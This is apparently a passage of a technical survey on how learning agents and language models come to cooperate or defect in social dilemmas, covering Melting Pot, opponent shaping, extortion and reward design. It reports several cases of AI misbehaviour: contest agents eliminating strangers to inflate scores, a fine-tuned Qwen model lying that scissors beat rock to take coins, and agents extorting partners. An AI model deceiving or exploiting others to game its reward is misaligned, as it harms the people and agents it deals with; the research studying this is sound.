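A better explanation may be that the agent learned to judge its partner. A simple classifier could predict from CECP's internal activity, but not from CEC's, whether the partner was an early, middle or late copy, and it became more accurate as the episode went on. CECP also acted differently depending on its partner's skill. In one situation, one pot needed a single onion and a nearer pot needed two. CECP put its onion in the nearer pot when its partner was skilled, apparently leaving the last one for the partner, but tended to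 finish the other pot itself when the partner was weak. Zhang and colleagues caution that the agent seemed to track general skill more than what a particular partner intended.

### Partners with other aims and partners who learn

In all these experiments, the training partners maximize the same reward as the agent or are still learning to, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The FCP agent kept adding onions, which ruined the soup and earned no reward. Its training partners had followed different conventions, but none had preferred tomatoes. The paper concludes that training partners also need to have different preferences, even ones that lower the score.

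FCP and CECP also freeze the training partners, so they cannot learn as people do. Carroll and colleagues observed players working out an agent's fixed route and moving out of its way. An agent trained only with frozen partners gets no practice at helping someone improve or noticing that a partner has changed its approach. People also have little time to learn when each round lasts 200 steps and pairs them with a new agent.

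### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, which places trained agents among an unfamiliar background population, also includes games where players' interests partly conflict. Its score is the average return of the trained agents, known as the focal population.

Each game has two kinds of scenario. In resident mode, most players are focal agents and a few are strangers. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority. A policy has to work in both, because a policy that is harmless when one agent follows it may be disastrous when everyone does.

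The game Clean Up shows why this is difficult. Seven players earn rewards by eating apples, but apples stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns no reward. The background players may be altruists, free riders, players who take turns, or reciprocators, which clean if others do. An agent that always cleans earns little reward among free riders, but if a whole group of agents never cleans, the apples soon run out.

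*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* found that maximizing collective reward often produced policies less robust to new social situations than maximizing individual reward. One possible reason is that shared rewards let agents specialize. An agent can spend the whole game cleaning and still be rewarded for the apples its partners eat. Placed among strangers, the same agent keeps cleaning but earns no reward for it. Agents that each do some cleaning and some eating depend less on who their partners are.

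### The Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest held in 2023 to test how much other researchers could improve on earlier results. Teams entered agents for Clean Up and three other games, and the organizers scored 23 teams on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Eight teams beat the best earlier result. Several of them used reinforcement learning, but the winner wrote its agents' rules by hand.

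The winning agents began one game, Territory, with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from a beam used to claim walls, so any neighbor that did not perform the same sequence had to be a stranger. Focal agents that met later also fired the beam to identify themselves. They then avoided attacking each other and went after the strangers. A private convention is a handicap in Overcooked, but here it let the agents recognize each other.

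Another team with hand-written rules did something similar in Clean Up. Its agents lined up by the river during the first 30 steps, counted their teammates and divided the work. If there were at least four of them, one cleaned, one cleaned only when necessary and the rest ate apples. In one scenario with reciprocators, the focal agents started cleaning to get the strangers to join in, then left the cleaning to them and ate apples.

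These strategies raised contest scores because only the focal agents' rewards counted. Suppose two focal agents and a stranger each earn 10 points from a shared territory. If the focal agents eliminate the stranger and split its share, they earn 15 each. Their contest score rises by half, but the group's total is still 30. Trivedi and colleagues report a case like this, in which two agents killed the only stranger and divided its territory.

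High-scoring teams often left the background players badly off, and the problem was worst among hand-written entries. But one team that used reinforcement learning also thought the ideal strategy in a version of the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else. Because its agents could not easily tell the two groups apart, the team trained them to cooperate with both.

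The organizers had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but their score measured only how well agents achieved their own goals. For future contests, they recommend also scoring the effect on the background players and ranking teams separately in each game. The top two teams did very well in some games and badly in others, and the winner was especially weak in the prisoner's dilemma. The hidden scenarios may also have been too similar to the practice ones, which would have helped teams that refined their rules by trial and error.

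The contest included only scenarios where an agent could reach its goals while promoting everyone's welfare, so it left out partners whose interests directly opposed the agents'. Its background players had finished learning, but they could still respond to what others did. Some, for example, stopped cooperating for good after one, two or three defections. An agent could avoid provoking these players, but it could not gradually teach a selfish player to cooperate.

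## Why learning agents defect, and training that changes it

An agent can teach a selfish partner to cooperate only if the two keep meeting, so that the partner's current actions affect its later payoffs. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for this, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose an agent plays the earlier prisoner's dilemma (payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1) against tit-for-tat for infinitely many rounds, with a discount factor of 0.9.

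| Agent's policy | Payoffs by round | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 5/(1 − 0.81) = 26.3 |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 14 |

Cooperating is best here because later rounds carry a lot of weight in the return. Alternating would return more than always cooperating if the discount factor were below 2/3, and always defecting would also return more if it were below 1/2.

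The calculation also depends on the partner responding to what the agent does. If the partner ignores history and cooperates with probability p in every round, defecting earns 1 + p more per round than cooperating, as in the one-round game, and 10(1 + p) more over the whole game.

Independent learners start out with partners that act almost at random, because their networks are untrained. Suppose the partner copies the agent's last move 60% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Cooperating then raises the chance that the partner cooperates next by only 20 percentage points. That is worth at most 0.9 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.72, while defecting gains at least 1 immediately. If the partner copied 90% of the time, cooperating would be worth at least 0.9 × 3 × 0.8 = 2.16, more than the agent could ever gain by defecting. But two learners that start near 50% both learn to defect before either becomes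 that reliable. Once the partner always defects, tit-for-tat returns 9, while defecting returns 10.

Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. Mutual tit-for-tat is also a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that most games that are at all complex have infinitely many equilibria, some of them very bad, so reaching one doesn't show that agents have learned to behave well.

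### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Language models do not start from random behavior. They have learned from human writing, and developers have trained them to be helpful, so they might resist this slide into defection. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using three repeated games for two players:

- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma:** The prompt never names the game, and it labels the actions A and B, so that a model cannot simply recall advice about it.
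- **Split No-Comm:** The players divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. They propose at the same time how much they want, without sending messages.
- **Trust-and-Split:** The players divide coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player sends a message before proposing, and the game reveals both hands afterwards.

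If the players ask for more items than there are, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests. With ten coins, a pair does best when the player who values them at 10 each takes them all, which averages 50 per player per round. If both always ask for ten, each gets five, worth either 50 or 5, for an average of 27.5. If one always asks for ten and the other asks only when it values the coins at 10, the greedy player averages 52.5 and its partner 25. Being greedy with a cooperative partner therefore raises a player's average by 2.5 and lowers the partner's by 25.

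The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, rewarding each player for its own payoff. All of them ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs gradually fell. In Split No-Comm, they learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, including items their partner valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins.

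Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to earn more at the larger one's expense. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The result held on average over three runs. A single run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, gave the same result. Both opponents were fixed, so neither could learn from being cheated in earlier games.

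### Taking the partner's learning into account

An independent learner improves its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. An agent that uses opponent shaping instead accounts for how its behavior changes what its partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, the best-known method of this kind. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), a LOLA agent improves the result it would get after its partner's next learning step, and treats that step as something its own policy can influence.

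Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the network weights of the agent and its partner, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. In the form given in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), with slightly simpler notation, the agent's update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

Each part has a separate role:

- ∇₁V₁ is ordinary learning, the change in the agent's weights that would most raise its return if its partner stayed the same.
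- ∇₂V₁ is how the agent's return would change if its partner's weights changed.
- ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how the agent's weights affect the direction in which its partner learns.
- δ and η are the sizes of the agent's and the partner's learning steps.

A small example shows why this favors reciprocity. Change the payoffs so that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Mutual cooperation then pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. The partner cooperates with probability q in every round. The agent repays each act of cooperation in the next round with probability r, and otherwise defects. If a repayment counts for 0.9 of its value because it comes a round later, the average payoffs per round are

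V₁ = q(2 − 0.9r) and V₂ = q(1.8r − 1)

For a given q, repaying only costs the agent, so ordinary learning lowers r. But the partner learns to cooperate only if r is above about 0.56, because below that it loses by cooperating. Let q and r both be 0.5, and η be 0.2. The ordinary term in the update of r is −0.9 × 0.5 = −0.45, and the shaping term is 0.2 × (2 − 0.45) × 1.8 = 0.56. Their sum is positive, so the agent repays more often, and soon often enough for its partner to gain from cooperating.

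In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* reports that differentiating through the partner's learning step was crucial to this result. But each agent assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA is also impractical for language models, according to Piche and colleagues, because its computation grows with the square of the number of weights.

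### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) introduced a form of opponent shaping that needs much less computation and uses advantages instead of the partner's weights. An action's advantage is the return expected after it minus the return expected beforehand, so it is positive when the action is better than the policy's average. The researchers assumed that a partner is more likely to choose actions with higher expected returns, and worked out how the agent should act to influence those returns.

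Ordinary policy-gradient training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

The sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most, indicates whether the game has been going well for the agent. A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the current round, which is positive if the round's actions help the partner. The weight β sets how much shaping matters, and γ is the discount factor.

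Suppose β is 1 and the agent's advantage was 2 in the previous round and 0 in every round before that. It now takes an action with an advantage of −1 for itself and 1 for its partner. The new quantity is −1 + 0.9 × 1 × (0.9 × 2) = 0.62, so training makes this generous action more likely. If the previous advantage had been −2, the result would be −2.62 and training would make the action less likely. When the game has been going badly for the agent, the extra term also favors actions that hurt the partner. The agent therefore learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment, much as tit-for-tat does.

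*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the method to more than two players by summing the extra term over all of an agent's partners. It multiplies every partner's advantage by the same sum of the agent's own past advantages, so the extra term does not distinguish a partner that defected from one that cooperated. This matters little with two players but could matter a lot with ten.

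Piche and colleagues made two additions to Advantage Alignment to use it with language models. They estimated each advantage by having the agents play several complete games under the same random conditions, such as the same hands, and comparing one game's return with the average of the others. They also stored earlier versions of the agent and sometimes used one as the training partner. Training requires the other player's advantages, but the finished model receives only the information an ordinary player would have.

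They trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way in eight runs per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperated. Against a partner that always defected, they lost only the first round. The next table shows the average payoff per round in the other two games, with the first-named player's payoff first.

| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
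|---|---|---|
| Two agents trained with Advantage Alignment | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and unconditional cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

The payoff of 109.8 is about 86% of what full cooperation would bring. Two greedy agents get about 65%, so the method closed roughly 60% of the gap between greed and full cooperation. The agents lost very little to greedy partners, while unconditional cooperators lost a great deal. But the agents also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, especially in Split No-Comm.

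In the most demanding test, Piche and colleagues kept the trained agent fixed and trained a new agent against it, rewarding the new agent only for its own payoff, as they had done against GPT-OSS-120B. This time the new agent could not gain an advantage and learned to cooperate, on average over eight runs. Training against a fixed agent that reciprocates can therefore lead a selfish learner to cooperate, which was not necessary with the frozen partners in Overcooked.

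Without the method's Advantage Alignment term, agents became greedy in every game, even with earlier versions of themselves as partners. With the term but without those partners, they became greedy only in Split No-Comm. Prompting an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, which can't be seen in the averages. Three attempts with a different model, Olmo3 7B, failed completely, and its output became malformed after about 400 steps. The researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model, so poor tuning may be the cause, but the positive results all come from a single family of models.

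### Extortion

An agent that can shape its partner's learning can use this ability unfairly. In the earlier example, the partner learns to cooperate whenever r is above 0.56. If the agent sets r to 0.6 and the partner always cooperates, the agent averages 1.46 per round and the partner 0.08. If the agent always repaid cooperation, it would average 1.1 and the partner 0.8. The partner still cooperates in the unfair case because defecting would earn it 0. Game theorists call this extortion, and William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of such strategies in 2012.

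Meulemans and colleagues found that extortion can be a step toward cooperation. They compared two types of agent. A naive learner remembers only the current game and updates its weights after each batch of games. A learning-aware agent remembers a long series of games, so it can observe its partner changing, and it updates its own weights only at the end of the series. Using exact calculations for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, they found three things:

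1. A learning-aware agent that trains against naive learners learns to extort them, even if it starts out always defecting.
2. Two agents that have learned extortion this way become cooperative when they train against each other. Each gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and neither can hold the other to an unfair share.
3. Agents that train in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware partners learn to cooperate, but a group with only learning-aware agents stays stuck in mutual defection.

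Learning-aware agents fail to cooperate without naive learners because they keep their weights fixed throughout a series of games. If every agent does this, none sees a partner learn, so none discovers that reciprocity can change what a partner learns. Naive learners provide that evidence, which moves agents from defection toward extortion. Other learning-aware agents then push them from extortion to cooperation.

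This also explains why LOLA agents cooperate when they look a few learning steps ahead, but try to extort each other and earn little reward when they look many steps ahead. With a few steps, the partner an agent imagines stays close to the real one, which is also trying to shape the agent. With many steps, the imagined partner becomes a naive learner that the agent can extort. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a new naive learner against one of these policies, the learner came to cooperate on unfair terms, which confirmed that the policy was an extortionate one rather than one that always defects.

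Applying the idea without exact calculations required correcting how the agent assigns credit. Suppose a naive learner updates its weights after 100 parallel games. A cooperative move in one game contributes only a hundredth of the update, but the updated policy then plays all 100 of the next games. An agent that counts only the move's effect within the same game misses most of the benefit. The COALA-PG algorithm also counts the effect on all later games. Agents trained with it cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners without being told which was which. With an earlier method, M-FOS, which puts too much weight on the current game, the whole group ended up defecting.

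COALA-PG also worked in a two-player version of Clean Up, the river-cleaning game from Melting Pot. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly and fired at each other less than agents trained with the earlier methods. They left more of the cleaning to naive partners, but those partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the earlier methods, because the river was cleaner and there was less fighting. An agent that is extorted can be better off than it would be under mutual defection, even though the division is unfair.

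### Cooperation from varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, tried to remove the special machinery. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, they proposed that an agent that learns in context could replace the naive learner. Such an agent adapts to its partner's actions during the game, so the partner can shape its behavior.

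Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds per game, with the same payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0. An agent's partner was another learning agent in half of the games and a fixed strategy in the rest. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent was never told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves.

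The researchers used two training methods. One was A2C, a standard RL algorithm. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the moves and rewards in a game. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds, then favors the move that leads to a higher return. With either method, agents trained in the mixed group learned to cooperate with each other without modeling a partner's weight updates or needing a separate class of naive learners.

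To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into stages:

1. **Adaptation:** They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out which strategy it faced and settle on the best response within a single game.
2. **Extortion:** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to steer the frozen one into cooperating on unfair terms. With A2C, it earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 that mutual cooperation pays. With PPI, it earned about 0.9, but still more than its partner.
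3. **Cooperation:** They trained two of these extortionate agents against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative during a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change.

When a group includes both learning agents and random strategies, three effects can occur at once. Playing against the random strategies keeps rewarding the agents for adapting, adapting makes them vulnerable to extortion, and agents that extort each other end up cooperating.

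Two changes to the training made cooperation collapse. Agents that trained only with other learners learned mutual defection. Agents also learned to defect when the random strategies remained but they were told at the start who their partner was, through either the five probabilities for a fixed strategy or a marker for a learning agent. Cooperation therefore required both varied partners and a reason to learn about a partner from its behavior.

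The researchers take this as evidence for the extortion account, but a simpler explanation is also possible. Some random strategies reward cooperation, so an agent that does not know its partner has a reason to cooperate and see how the partner responds. An agent told that its partner is another learner can keep a separate policy for learners, and that policy can end up defecting, as in ordinary self-play. The staged experiments support the extortion account better because each isolates one step of it. Early in mixed training, agents also tried to extort each other at the start of a game and then became more cooperative, which fits that account.

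The evidence comes from one two-player game, played by small networks with 128 units in the memory layer. When trained with A2C, pairs of extortionate agents first moved toward cooperation, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random starting conditions. A third player would make it harder to tell who is responding to whom, and a strategy that pressures one partner might accidentally reward or punish another.

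Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach could scale to large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied data. Piche and colleagues showed that these properties are not enough, since their language models became greedy under ordinary training. But those models trained only with copies of themselves, as Weis and colleagues' agents did when they learned to defect. A natural next experiment would be to train language models with some partners that learn and others that follow random fixed strategies, without telling the models which is which.

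### Language models without this training

Developers can also change the rules of the game instead of the model's weights. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named the higher one also pays the other $2, so each wants to name a price just below the other's.

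When the models played only once, nearly all of them defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning, but GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games. The prompts told each model to maximize its own points, which made defecting the correct response, so the experiment does not show how these models would behave with a more open-ended goal.

The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

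- **Repetition:** The same players keep meeting, with an 80% chance of another round each time. They see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Partners change every round, but players see a new partner's recent actions. In an extended version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** A player can let a mediator choose for it. For example, a mediator could cooperate if everyone delegates to it and defect otherwise, so that nobody gains by staying out.
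- **Contracts:** Players can agree on payments that depend on what they do. In the prisoner's dilemma they used, which pays 2 each for mutual cooperation and 3 to a lone defector, a rule that any defector pays the other player 2 would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other does.

For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals and voted on them. The next table shows the average payoff under each mechanism across the four games, on a scale from 0% (all models defect) to 100% (all cooperate). The last column shows payoffs after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common, as if users were switching to them.

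| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | 32% | Not calculated |
| Extended reputation | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation among rational players, though mechanisms that rely on repeated play need a high enough chance of another round. In practice, the models handled some of these mechanisms much better than others. Contracts and mediation worked best, but contracts require someone who can enforce payments, and mediation requires a trustworthy third party. Repetition needs neither, so its result after selection is the most encouraging.

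Selection under repetition changes only how common each model is. Models that reciprocate continue to do so, and models that others can easily exploit become rare. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself and can remove the reciprocity. High cooperation after selection is therefore consistent with Piche and colleagues' finding that training for individual reward destroyed cooperation in repeated games. It doesn't show that cooperation would survive further training on the same games.

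Some models had more difficulty with the three-player public goods game. In the repeated version, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, before anyone had given them a reason to. Models were also worse at designing mediators for this game and the traveler's dilemma than for the other games. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each combination of players was repeated only three times, so the overall pattern is more informative than the ranking of individual models.

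Reputation had the weakest effect, and giving models more information about the past weakened it further. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, the opposite of what a reputation system should encourage. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports a similar problem with longer histories. In one social dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, answering without explicit reasoning, cooperated 99.1% of the time when it saw one past round and 25.3% when it saw 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost 100% of the time regardless of how many past rounds it saw, which is not necessarily better, since near-constant cooperation is easy to exploit.

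Some models withhold help even when they lose nothing by giving it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) analyzed 8,807 private reasoning passages from agents that needed information from each other. Sharing was always the best policy, but weaker-performing models treated it as a negotiation. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times, while Gemini 2.5 Pro planned to answer others' requests first to build goodwill. Agents had nothing to gain by defecting in this task, so changing the payoffs would not address the cause. The weaker performers would first have to recognize that they were not in a social dilemma.

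## Rewards that take other agents into account

Agents defect in a social dilemma because their own rewards favor it, so a designer can also encourage cooperation by changing the rewards. The simplest change is to give every agent the sum of everyone's rewards. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma (payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1), both players would receive 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating would raise an agent's reward by 1 if its partner cooperates and by 3 if its partner defects, so there would no longer be a dilemma.

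Rewarding each agent with the total of all agents' rewards makes learning harder, because its reward then depends on what all the others do. Suppose a useful action adds 1 to the total, and each other agent's reward varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of 2. The combined reward of the other agents then has a standard deviation of 4 if there are four of them and 8 if there are 16. Detecting the same gain in twice as much noise takes about four times as many episodes. This is a credit-assignment problem, since the agent must work out which part of the reward its own action caused. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) also mentions the "lazy agent problem", in which an agent that does nothing still receives the reward its partners earn.

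In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tried giving each of five agents its own reward plus a fraction of everyone else's. The best fraction, 0.85, raised the group's total reward in two games, but the agents' own rewards were very unequal. In the river-cleaning game Cleanup, every solution with a total above 20 left at least one agent with no reward of its own. Such a division of labor may suit a fixed group, but Melting Pot found that shared rewards often made policies less robust with unfamiliar agents.

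These cooperators can also be exploited. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating makes the two agents' total reward 5 instead of 2, so the agent keeps cooperating and gets nothing itself, like the unconditional cooperators in Piche and colleagues' experiments.

### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues let each agent keep its own reward but subtracted a penalty when rewards were unequal. They adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999:

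Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, rⱼ is another agent's, and N is the number of agents. α weights the penalty for having less than others, which is roughly envy, and β weights the penalty for having more, which is roughly guilt.

Suppose one player defects and earns 5 while the other cooperates and earns 0. If β is 0.5, guilt lowers the defector's reward to 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If α is 1, envy lowers the cooperator's reward to −5. Envy therefore makes it even worse to cooperate with a defector, but it also makes punishment worthwhile. If the cooperator can give up 1 to reduce the defector's reward by 3, the rewards before envy become −1 and 2, and the cooperator's total rises from −5 to −1 − 3 = −4, whereas a selfish player would only lose 1.

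In longer games, agents earn rewards at different times, so the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. The penalty applies at every step, so small weights add up. If the totals fade by 5% a step, one apple counts as 1, then 0.95, then 0.90 and so on, for a sum of 20. With two agents, a guilt weight of 0.05 would therefore eventually cancel the whole reward for an apple if the other agent had none. The best weights in the experiments were 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt.

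Groups of five agents played Cleanup and a second game, Harvest. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby. The chance of regrowth is 5% per step with at least three apples nearby, 0.5% with one and zero with none, so agents that pick every apple in an area get no more there for the rest of the episode. In both games, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's by 50.

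| Motive | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt in all five agents | Large improvement, with two agents cleaning consistently | Small improvement |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even with only one envious agent |

In Cleanup, cleaning quickly reduces an agent's guilt because it produces apples for others. Envy leads agents to punish, but a fine for not cleaning does little to make cleaning attractive. In Harvest, agents only have to hold back, and an envious agent fines others right when they take too much. When the researchers delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. The motives therefore seem to help largely by immediately penalizing actions that do harm later.

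Both motives have drawbacks. Envious agents in Harvest lost much of their gains to fines. Guilt worked only when most of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. In a smaller game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, although they gained nothing from it. The formula penalizes inequality, which agents can reduce by making others poorer.

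### Influence over other agents

The main proposal of Jaques and colleagues does not require agents to see each other's rewards. It pays an agent for changing what others do. After agent k acts, the program calculates how likely agent j would have been to take each of its own actions if k had acted differently. It averages these predictions, weighting each by how likely k was to choose that alternative, and compares the average with how j responds to what k really did:

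influence reward = Σⱼ D_KL(p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ))

The first distribution is j's behavior given k's action aₖ, the second is the average, and sⱼ is what j observes. D_KL is the divergence used earlier for information gain. Suppose k is equally likely to go left or right, and j goes the same way 90% of the time. On average, j goes left half the time. When k goes left, the reward is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

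If j ignored k, the reward would be zero. The unreliable lever gave the same figure for empowerment because the influence reward measures, on average, k's control over j's actions.

The researchers tested three versions. The first used the co-players' actual policies to calculate influence through actions, the second rewarded influence through messages, and in the third, each agent learned its own model of the others. The table shows the total reward of five agents.

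| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion, from the earlier study | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence calculated from a learned model | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the game reward alone in both games, but each beat inequity aversion in only one. The scores come from the best settings found in a search. They exclude Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, since those runs scored well only because fewer agents were using up the supply.

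In one Cleanup run, the influencing agent moved only when it was going for an apple, so agents that could not see the apples could tell from its movements whether any had grown. In another test, an agent could free a trapped partner or eat apples. It freed its partner in 88% of episodes with the influence reward and 0% without it.

However, the formula measures how much a partner's behavior changes, whether or not the change benefits the partner. An agent that blocks a corridor may influence its partner as much as one that leads it to an apple. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative, but argue that messages avoid the problem because a listener trained only on the game reward can ignore messages that don't help it. Agents that were more influenced by messages did tend to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But the same agents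 met repeatedly, so an unreliable speaker would have lost its influence, which may not happen when agents meet only once.

Language models can also learn to influence others for their own benefit. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) used games such as Avalon, in which players conceal which side they are on. Models learned to steer other players' votes when explicitly rewarded for doing so.

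### Doing what neighbors expect

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, rewarded agents for being predictable. Curiosity rewards usually pay for prediction error, but this method subtracts it:

intrinsic reward = −average over neighbors j of ‖o′ − fⱼ(o, a)‖

Here fⱼ(o, a) is what neighbor j expects the agent to observe after taking action a, and o′ is what the agent actually observes. Suppose two agents need to cover two goals. If each expects the nearer agent to take a goal, that agent gets more reward for doing so, and its partner can look for the other goal. Novelty-seeking might help both agents find the goals, but it does not help them decide which goal each should take. In practice an agent cannot read its neighbors' predictions, so it uses its own model instead. With rivals, the reward has the opposite sign, so the agent gets more reward by surprising them.

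The table shows average game rewards, using the best variant of each method.

| Task | No intrinsic reward | Curiosity | ELIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar agents cover three goals | 139 | 134 | 156 |
| Five similar agents cover five goals | 460 | 497 | 498 |
| Four agents of two types cover four goals | 284 | 286 | 312 |
| Six agents of two types cover six goals | 617 | 703 | 647 |
| Three football attackers try to score | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.025 |

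The football difference is well within the uncertainty, and the result with five similar agents is effectively a tie. Curiosity did better with six agents of different sizes and speeds, possibly because their movements were harder to predict. No variant of ELIGN was best in every test, so a designer would also have to know which one to use.

Ma and colleagues suspect that their method did well partly because these tasks require little exploration. They suggest that a rescue team would need curiosity to find an injured person and predictability to carry that person together. Rewarding predictability also creates the reverse of the noisy TV problem. An agent that stands still is very easy to predict, so the game reward has to be large enough to make it move.

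### Paying each other

An agent can also change its partners' rewards by giving them some of its own. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a two-player game called Escape Room. One player must pull a lever, and lose 1 by doing so, before the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Neither has a reason to pull the lever for nothing, but a transfer of slightly more than 1 would make it worthwhile and leave the other player with almost 9.

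Ordinary reinforcement learning has difficulty discovering such payments. The partner may change its behavior only after many learning updates, while the payer looks for a benefit within the same episode. The researchers' method, LIO, therefore gives each agent a separate network that sets payments and trains it as follows:

1. The agents play, and the network decides how much to pay each partner for its actions.
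2. Each partner updates its policy using its game reward plus the payments.
3. The agents play again with their updated policies.
4. The payer adjusts its payments to increase its own game reward in the second round of play, minus a cost for what it paid in the first.

LIO is a form of opponent shaping, but the agent shapes its partner by giving it rewards and remains free to choose its other actions. In Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9, while agents that couldn't reward each other got a negative total. Agents that could give rewards as an ordinary action succeeded in some runs and failed in others. In a two-player version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

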